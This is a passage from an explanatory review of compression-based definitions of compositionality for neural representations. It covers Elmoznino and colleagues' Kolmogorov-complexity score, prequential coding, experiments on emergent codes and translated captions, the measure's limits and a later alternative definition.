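| Words per chunk | Fell | Fell |
| Width of grammar | Fell | Noisy, loosely related |
| Depth of grammar | Fell | Noisy, loosely related |

The result for sentence length follows from the size of the table. The sentence vector always has 64 numbers, divided equally among the words in the sentence. With 4 words per sentence, each word gets 16 numbers, so the table for 10 words contains 160. With 16 words per sentence, each word gets 4 numbers and the table contains 40. Longer sentences also take more bits to write, which raises the numerator. Elmoznino and colleagues think the measure should rise with sentence length, since a representation with one-word sentences has no parts to combine.

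A larger vocabulary affects both parts of the ratio. With very few words, the score is low because the sentences can express little. Each added word makes the sentences slightly more informative but also adds an entry to the table, and eventually the table grows faster than the information. With longer sentences, the score peaked at a larger vocabulary.

A table of chunks is much larger than a table of single words. With 10 words, the single-word table contains 40 numbers, the table for the 100 possible pairs contains 800, and the table for the 10,000 possible sequences of four contains 160,000. Both measures fell in this experiment, as they should if a word's meaning depends increasingly on the words around it.

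In the chunk experiment, Elmoznino and colleagues computed the score from the program that had generated the vectors, assuming that no shorter program exists. But the 1,000 vectors contain only 64,000 numbers in total, so once the chunks are four words long, listing the vectors is shorter than including the table. The score should be close to its minimum of 1 either way, so the direction of the result doesn't change. Still, even in an artificial case, the program someone used to create a representation need not be the shortest one, which the definition requires.

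In the grammar experiments, the vocabulary had 100 words, each with a vector of 10 numbers. Each rule combined two vectors into one using a linear map of 200 numbers. Every pair of categories at a level had its own rule, so a level with three categories added nine rules and 1,800 numbers to f, and a level with four added 16 rules and 3,200 numbers. C(Z) therefore fell as the grammar became wider or deeper. This result matches the idea that natural language gets its power from a few rules that speakers use repeatedly.

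These experiments check whether C(Z) agrees with intuition, but some of the intuitions are firmer than others. Most people would agree that a language becomes less compositional when words change meaning depending on the words next to them. It is less obvious that a language becomes less compositional when each word has a richer meaning, which is how Elmoznino and colleagues interpret the fall in C(Z) with longer vectors. They reason that the added information comes from the words themselves and not from combining them. That describes the ratio accurately, but a linguist could reply that adding detail to a dictionary leaves the grammar as compositional as before.

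### Prequential coding

Nobody knows the shortest program for a real network, so Elmoznino and colleagues estimated its length with prequential coding. Blier and Ollivier (2018) used this method in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* to measure how well deep networks compress data.

Suppose Alice and Bob have the same photographs but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. They agree in advance on a network design, a training procedure and a random seed. Alice sends the first few labels uncompressed. Both then train the network on those labels and get identical results. Alice uses the network's predictions to encode the next batch of labels, so a label to which the network gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Bob can decode them because he has the same network. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process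 until Bob has every label. He can then train the final network himself, so Alice never has to send its weights.

If θᵢ is the network after i examples and Dᵢ₊₁ is the next example, the total cost is

L_preq = Σ −log₂ p(Dᵢ₊₁ | θᵢ).

K(Z|W^L) can be estimated by having Alice send Bob the vectors or objects that go with sentences they both already have. Her message is short if the network quickly learns to predict the meanings of new sentences. In the bit-count example, an ideal learner built to join word meanings end to end would need 80 bits the first time it met each word and none afterwards, for a total of 800. If the mapping were arbitrary, it would need 240 bits for each new sentence, or 240,000 for all 1,000. These are the same lengths as before, although nobody has written down f, so prequential coding connects the length of a rule to how quickly it can be learned.

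Blier and Ollivier tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Sending its 60,000 labels without a model takes 199,000 bits. Prequential coding reduced this to 4,100 bits, with a network that correctly recognized 99.5% of new digits. Sending a network's weights directly, at 32 bits each, would have taken more than 8.6 million bits. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, they compressed the labels from 166,000 bits to 45,300. They also proved that no method can compress most sets of random labels by more than a few bits, even though a large network can memorize them. Code length is therefore a better guide than training accuracy to whether a network has found a rule.

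The method gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest description, and that limit can be well above the true length. A large network may predict poorly at first because it has seen few examples. Blier and Ollivier's best network for CIFAR-10 predicted labels better than uniform guessing after about 1,000 images, but its total code length did not fall below that of guessing until about 5,000. Retraining after every example would take too long, so researchers retrain after each block of examples. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the same shortcut.

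Many researchers also divide the total between the data and the network. The number of bits needed to encode each new example usually falls during training and then levels off. On a graph of this number, the area below the final level is the number of bits needed to encode the data given the final network. The area between that level and the curve estimates the length of the network itself. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses this estimate but describes it as crude.

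Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, point out that the subtraction had only an informal justification, because the bits Alice sends encode only labels, not weights. They prove that when the final network fits its training data almost perfectly, the area above the final level is, on average, at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, relative to the weights that the training procedure tends to produce. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the correlation between this area and the gap between performance on training data and on new data was above 0.9.

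C^L(Z) does not depend on this division. Its denominator is the combined length of the meaning function and the corrections, and the prequential total estimates this sum. Since the total may be too high, the score may be too low.

### Codes that networks invent

The first real codes that Elmoznino and colleagues measured came from a game like the one in Andreas's experiments, but with one object at a time. A speaker describes the object in an invented message, and a listener has to identify it. Each object had two attributes with 8 possible values each, and each message had two words from a vocabulary of 8, so there were 64 possible objects and 64 possible messages. Networks usually learn to succeed at such games, but often with codes that assign messages to objects arbitrarily.

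Almost all of the 64! ways to give each object its own message are arbitrary codes, and specifying one takes about 296 bits. A code that uses one word for each attribute and always the same word for the same value takes only about 32 bits to specify: 15.3 for each of the two word lists and one for the order of the attributes. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) generalizes this argument by showing that the upper limit on the Kolmogorov complexity of a compositional mapping is far below the complexity of a typical one-to-one mapping.

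Researchers can make regular codes more likely with iterated learning, a method that imitates the way a language passes from parents to children. Every so often, they reset the networks and train them on the previous generation's messages before the game resumes. This favors simple codes, because a new generation can learn them from few examples. If simplicity were the only pressure, however, the networks could use one message for many objects. The need to communicate keeps messages distinct, but that pressure alone can produce arbitrary codes. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) calls the first kind of code degenerate and the second holistic. C^L(Z) reflects both pressures, since an expressive code raises the numerator and a complicated one raises the denominator.

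Elmoznino and colleagues trained networks with and without iterated learning, using five random seeds, then collected 50 messages for each object, or 3,200 message-object pairs. To measure K(Z|W^L), they trained a small network with two hidden layers to predict the object from the message, adding 50 pairs at a time. They set aside 400 pairs to decide when to stop training.

The codes from iterated learning had a much lower prequential cost and therefore a higher C^L(Z). Codes from ordinary training scored 1, the lowest possible value, which Elmoznino and colleagues interpret as an entirely arbitrary mapping from messages to objects. The two kinds of code ranked in the same order on topological similarity. Elmoznino and colleagues consider C^L(Z) more informative because its values have a meaning on their own, whereas a topological similarity of 0.3, for example, is useful only for comparison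 with another code.

The ranking of the two kinds of code is more reliable than the arbitrary code's score of 1. Elmoznino and colleagues give K(Z) as 64 × log₂ 64 = 384 bits, which counts each object once, although each occurs 50 times in the data. If the speaker always used the same message for an object, an ideal learner of an arbitrary code would need about 6 bits for each of the 64 messages and none for repetitions, which comes to 384 bits and a score of 1. If the numerator counted all 3,200 pairs, it would be 19,200 bits, and the same code would score 50. The ranking would not change, because both kinds of code have the same numerator.

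### Captions in several languages

Linguists disagree about whether all human languages are equally compositional. Some think a language that is less regular in one respect tends to be more regular in another. Others think languages with many adult learners, such as English, come under pressure to become simpler and more regular.

Elmoznino and colleagues applied C^L(Z) to this question using 414,010 English captions from COCO, a large collection of photographs. They translated the captions into French, Spanish, German and Japanese with a 3.3-billion-parameter model. As a proxy for each sentence's meaning, they used the vector a multilingual model produced for it. They left English out of the measurement because the multilingual model had probably been trained on far more English than any other language.

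There were too few captions to learn a whole vocabulary from scratch, so the learner kept the multilingual model's word vectors, and only the later layers, which combine the words, were reset. The estimate therefore measures only how much the learner must learn to combine words whose meanings it already has. In that respect it is closer to the standard definition, whose composing function also receives the meanings of the parts.

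They retrained the learner at 15 dataset sizes, from 1,000 captions to nearly all of them, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. The prequential costs were very similar across the four languages, with Japanese slightly lower than the rest. They did not measure K(Z) but assumed it was the same for every language, reasoning that all languages can express the same range of ideas. The scores are therefore relative, with German set at 1, and Japanese scored slightly higher than the others. Topological similarity was close to zero for most of the languages and −0.2 for Japanese, which would make Japanese the least compositional of the four.

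Elmoznino and colleagues conclude that their definition supports the view that languages are equally compositional. They caution, however, that the translation model and the multilingual model may each be better at some languages than others, and that the multilingual model's vectors probably leave out much of what a sentence means to a human reader.

The experiment is also better evidence of how evenly one model treats four languages than of how those languages developed. Multilingual models of this kind learn to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors, so Z is nearly the same for each language. This makes it more reasonable to assume that K(Z) is the same too. But all the sentences are also translations of the same simple English captions, so differences between the languages had little chance to appear.

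### Comparison with Zadrozny's definition

Zadrozny had already used the shortest description to exclude arbitrary mappings, as in his grammar for "kick bucket". The 2024 paper by Elmoznino and colleagues does not cite him. Zadrozny summarized his proposal as the simplest semantics that obeys the compositionality principle. He also thought that compositionality comes in degrees. He suggested comparing meaning functions by description length and by how much of the language they cover, but did not combine the two into a score.

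The main difference is that Zadrozny's definition requires the analyst to supply sentences and their meanings, so the words are given, while C(Z) requires only the vectors and derives the symbols from them. Only C(Z) therefore applies, even in principle, to a vision model or a brain whose states come without sentences.

C^L(Z) is closer to Zadrozny's approach because it also starts with given sentences. But Zadrozny requires the meaning of a phrase to be a function of the meanings of its parts, whereas f may use the symbols directly. A language of 1,000 sentences with random meanings can also satisfy his conditions, but if each sentence occurs once, its C^L(Z) is close to 1, because knowing the sentences hardly shortens the description of their meanings.

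## Limits of the compression measure and a later alternative

In theory, C(Z) fills the four gaps in the standard definition. But two researchers with the same table of activation vectors will agree on its score only if they can both find the shortest program that prints the table, or come close.

### Estimating the score

A researcher could in principle run every possible program in parallel and keep the shortest one that has printed the table so far. But some programs never stop, and no general method can identify which ones, so a shorter program may still turn up later. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) notes that K is "upper semicomputable", which means estimates can approach the true value from above. In general, nobody can know when they have reached it.

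Elmoznino and colleagues concede that C(Z) is uncomputable, and they did not estimate it for any trained network. They assumed the same K(Z) for every language in the caption experiment, so the result can show that one language scores 5% higher than another, but not whether both score near 1 or near 100.

Their proposed estimator for C(Z) trains networks to turn each vector into symbols and back. Training minimizes the number of bits for the sentences and the corrections, but leaves out the length of the meaning function, f. In the earlier table of 10,000 regular vectors, three-word sentences and single symbols take the same number of bits and need no corrections, so training does not favor either. But f is 300 times longer with single symbols, and the score is 1.4 instead of 126.

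Elmoznino and colleagues suggest steering training toward a short f either by relying on the tendency of trained networks to find simple solutions or by adding a penalty, for example on large weights. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) gives the weight penalty some theoretical support. It proves that, for one class of networks, the smallest total weight that suffices to output a long string x is roughly proportional to K(x)/log₂ K(x). But this result concerns the best possible weights, which training may not find.

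Discrete symbols also make the networks hard to train. Gradient descent needs small changes in the weights to have small effects, but a choice between two symbols changes abruptly. The usual workarounds approximate the gradient, and training is often unstable or leaves the network using very few of its symbols. Elmoznino and colleagues expect estimates to depend on the architecture, the training settings and the amount of data. They grant that methods restricted to linear functions may be more stable because they leave the researcher fewer choices.

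Elmoznino and colleagues answer that an abstract definition lets people design many estimators that balance flexibility and stability differently. That is a good reason to keep the definition as a target. But two researchers who use it may reach different verdicts unless they first agree on an estimator, much as users of the standard definition must first agree on a grammar. Elmoznino and colleagues also think it may be possible to extend the definition from discrete parts to continuous ones.

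### The programming language and the form of the program

Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most roughly the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other. Elmoznino and colleagues consider worries about this overblown, as long as the language is reasonable and has no commands designed specifically for the object being described. A few hundred extra bits matter little for a long string.

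They can matter in a ratio with a small denominator. Suppose that f takes 1,600 bits in another language instead of 800. The whole program for the regular table gets less than 1% longer, but the table's score falls from 126 to 63. An estimator that found an f 800 bits longer than the shortest one would also halve the score. The regular table would still be far ahead of the arbitrary table, which would score 1.4, but comparisons between two highly compositional representations are much less reliable.

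The definition also assumes that the shortest program produces sentences first and then uses f to turn them into vectors. If the shortest program has some other form, the estimate of K(Z) can be far too high. Elmoznino and colleagues defend the assumption because they want to test whether neural representations have the symbolic structure that many researchers believe conscious human thought has. A representation without this structure would get a high estimate of K(Z), which would reveal the lack of structure even if the true value were lower.

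This defense does not cover every case. One exception is a table whose 10,000 rows are consecutive 240-digit stretches of the binary digits of π. A short program of about 1,000 bits can print this table without any sentences. A program of the assumed form can use row numbers as its sentences, at 13.3 bits each, and let f calculate the digits in each row. The estimate of K(Z) is then about 134,000 bits, which is indeed far too high. But the score is 134, slightly above that of the regular table, even though changing one digit of a row number changes the whole vector in no useful pattern. Shuffling the rows, as random sampling would, brings the true K(Z) much closer to the estimate but does not change the score.

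So C(Z) can be high because f is short, even if f does not build the vector from reusable pieces. A neural network would almost certainly fail to learn that the rows come from π, so an estimate based on one would put the score near 1. That score is more sensible, but it results from the network's limits rather than from the definition.

### The number of rows

The score also depends on how many rows the researcher collects. Let N be the number of rows, H the average number of bits per sentence and h the average number of correction bits per row. The formula for C(Z) then becomes

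C(Z) = 1 + [K(p_w) + N × H] / [K(f) + N × h].

If there are no corrections, h is 0 and the denominator stays the same as N grows, but the numerator increases because every new row adds a sentence. With the arbitrary lookup table and a million rows, the sentences take about 9.97 million bits and f still takes 240,000, so the score rises from 1.4 to 42.5. The mapping has not changed, since the additional rows only repeat the same 1,000 sentences.

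If there are corrections, the numerator and denominator both grow with N, so the fixed lengths of p_w and f matter less and less. The score approaches 1 + H/h, which does not contain K(f). With enough data, a regular mapping and an arbitrary one therefore get almost the same score if their sentences and corrections have the same encoded lengths. The table shows this for the earlier example, omitting K(p_w) because it is tiny.

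| Mapping | 10,000 rows | 1 million rows | 100 million rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, no corrections | 126 | 12,458 | about 1.2 million |
| Arbitrary, no corrections | 1.4 | 42.5 | 4,153 |
| Regular, 1 bit of correction per row | 10.2 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Arbitrary, 1 bit of correction per row | 1.4 | 9.0 | 10.9 |

Elmoznino and colleagues do not discuss this consequence. Their appendix gives a formula for the lookup-table experiments, and N appears in the term for the sentences but not in the term for the table, so the formula implies the same growth. They never varied the number of rows in their experiments with artificial vectors.

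Fixing the sample size makes many comparisons fair, and the caption experiment used the same number of captions for each language. But the size chosen can determine which of two representations counts as more compositional. With 10,000 rows, the regular mapping with corrections scores 10.2 and the arbitrary mapping without them scores 1.4. Above about 239,000 rows, the arbitrary mapping scores higher, and at a million rows it scores 42.5 while the regular mapping scores 11.0.

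Counting each possible sentence once would be a natural choice for a small artificial language, but a vision model has no comparable list of inputs. Researchers could instead report the length of f separately from the length of the encoded sentences and corrections, but they would lose the single score.

### Structure that appears only in the whole

Eric Elmoznino proposed a different definition in 2025 and presented it with Lajoie in *Defining and quantifying compositional structure* at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Under this definition, an object is compositional relative to a division into parts if the best model of the whole is not easy to derive from the best models of the parts.

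The main example comes from computer programs. A program's library is the set of functions that it defines once and can reuse, and the best library is the one that makes the program as a whole shortest. Suppose that one fragment of a program does linear algebra, so its best library includes a function for multiplying matrices. Another fragment repeatedly needs the norm of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and its best library defines this function from scratch. Once a programmer joins the two fragments, the norm function can be shorter. It can call the matrix function to multiply the vector by itself, which gives the sum of the squared entries, and then take the square root. Neither of the original libraries contained this definition.

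Joining fragments doesn't always have this effect. If the second fragment only reuses the first one's library, the library stays the same. If the fragments are unrelated, the best library for the whole consists of their two separate libraries. Under the definition, neither case adds new compositional structure.

In their 2026 paper on the definition, Elmoznino and colleagues extend it from programs to any string of data. A model m now plays the part of the library, and the length of a description is

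L_m(x) = K(m) + l_m(x),

where l_m(x) is the number of bits for whatever the model leaves unexplained. The best model, m_x, gives the shortest total, and if several models tie, it is the simplest of them. When x consists of x_a followed by x_b, the amount of new compositional structure is

C(x_a, x_b → x) = K(m_x | m_a, m_b),

where m_a and m_b are the best models of the two parts. In the example with the norm, this amount is small, since one short line of code is enough to turn the old libraries into the new one.

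This definition concerns the internal organization of a single object, such as an image, a piece of music or a table of activations, whereas the standard definition and C(Z) both concern a mapping from expressions to meanings. Its formula contains no expressions and no meaning function, so it avoids the trouble with synonyms, but it also cannot be used to determine whether "kick the bucket" gets its meaning from its words. A linguist and a machine-learning researcher could both accept it and still disagree about whether English is compositional in the standard sense.

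Other researchers had proposed algorithmic mutual information, K(x_a) + K(x_b) − K(x), for a similar purpose. It measures how much shorter a joint description is than two separate ones. Two fragments that already have the same library have high mutual information, but joining them reveals nothing new. Elmoznino and colleagues argue that, except in exact ties, a positive score on their measure implies positive mutual information, but not the reverse. They describe the argument as idealized because it ignores small additive terms.

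The new measure handles extra data better than C(Z). Once a sample is large enough to reveal its regularities, joining it to another sample of the same kind adds almost nothing. However, summing the scores from several joins brings the problem back. If a researcher splits a dataset into two similar halves and then splits each half repeatedly, the sum counts the same regularities once for each half, so doubling the data roughly doubles the sum. In their experiments, Elmoznino and colleagues avoid this by dividing each score by the size of the joined piece and averaging over joins of the same scale.

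### Choosing the division and the models

The score depends on where the analyst divides the object. Let A and B be unrelated random blocks of 1,000 bits each, and let the models be grammars, which can name any block that occurs twice. The string ABAB has 2,000 bits of repeated material. Two ways of dividing the string give the following scores, ignoring small terms.

| Division | New structure inside the parts | New structure at the last join | Sum |
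|---|---|---|---|
| AB and AB | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| A and BAB | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The first division seems more natural because the string is one block printed twice. In the second, B already repeats inside BAB, so only A is new at the last join.

Elmoznino and colleagues leave open which division is right, but conjecture that it is the one with the largest sum over all joins. One of their reasons is that if a division of the whole has the largest possible sum, so does its division of every piece, so the structure of a piece does not depend on what surrounds it. But the conjecture does not select the natural division of ABAB. Both divisions have the same sum, and no other has a larger one, because each block occurs only twice. The analyst must therefore still supply a division, much as the standard definition requires the analyst to supply a structure.

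The amount of structure the definition finds also depends on which models the analyst allows. A grammar must contain the repeated block in full as one of its rules, which is why the string above has 2,000 bits of structure. The definition also allows a broader class, which includes every probability distribution that a program can compute. One of these is "a random block of 2,000 bits, printed twice", which takes very few bits to state and leaves the contents of the block unexplained. The total length is about the same as before, and ties go to the simplest model, so nearly all the compositional structure disappears. A table of arbitrary vectors that recur is a similar case, so whether the definition rejects it depends on the class of models chosen.

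In their experiments, Elmoznino and colleagues fixed both choices in advance and searched for objects with high compositionality scores. They evolved strings of 128 symbols, using grammars as models and dividing each string repeatedly into halves. For comparison, they evolved strings whose grammars were as long as possible. Over ten runs, the high-scoring strings had more deeply nested patterns, even though their grammars had fewer and shorter rules. A similar experiment with small images, which they ran only three times, produced pictures with recurring shapes and a common palette. The comparison images often consisted of unrelated colored bands.

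These results show that the score differs from the total amount of structure, and that high scores correspond to patterns people recognize as hierarchical. They don't show what a trained network's activations would score. Elmoznino and colleagues say they have not tested how stable the scores are across compression methods. Their practical version doesn't give an upper or lower bound on the ideal quantity, because it compares whichever models the search finds.

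### Later work and compositional generalization

Other researchers have mostly drawn on this work without testing C(Z) itself. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) cites the definition as background for the possibility that the mapping from concepts to vectors is nonlinear. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) applies description length to explanations of how a network works. Its "compositional description length" adds the length needed to describe the network's components and their arrangement to the length needed to interpret each component. The paper proves that this sum is an upper bound on the length of the shortest description of the explanation and proposes it as a practical substitute. It treats the first length as objective and the second as subjective, so two interpreters could still get different totals.

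Elmoznino and colleagues hypothesize that representations with high C(Z) will help networks handle new combinations, because a simple f should assign sensible vectors to new sentences. They offer no theoretical guarantee and have not tested the hypothesis. They plan to measure C(Z) for many models and compare the scores with performance on new combinations, but they first need a working estimator. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* similarly uses learning theory to predict that, when one network sends codes to another, it should be harder for the receiver to generalize from arbitrary codes because they are more complex.

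A good representation may also not be enough, because the rest of the network has to use it well. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) studied kernel models, a mathematically tractable kind of learner, with inputs that already had a compositional structure. These models can only add up values for components and combinations that appeared in training, so they can fail on a task in which two components interact in a new way, even if each component has its own separate part of the vector. C(Z) counts such vectors among the most compositional, so a high score does not guarantee success.

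*Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) suggests why older scores have often failed to correlate with generalization. In its experiments, the codes of larger models had lower topological similarity (r = −0.63 between score and model size). It interprets such scores as measures of a code's regularity, and argues that many codes are regular enough to generalize well without being as regular as possible. If so, C^L(Z) may have the same problem, because it also keeps rising as a code becomes more regular.

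A score that does not use compression has more direct evidence behind it. *Representational Homomorphism Error Predicts Compositional Generalization In Language Models* measures how far a network's vectors depart from the standard definition's equation for a composing function. In small transformers trained on artificial commands, this error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on new combinations. Adding noise made the representations less compositional in a predictable way, while the choice of architecture had little effect. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026), a longer paper on the same measure, interprets high error as a sign that the network has memorized its examples or entangled their parts. The commands came from a known grammar, so the researchers already had the expressions and structures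 that C(Z) was meant to find.
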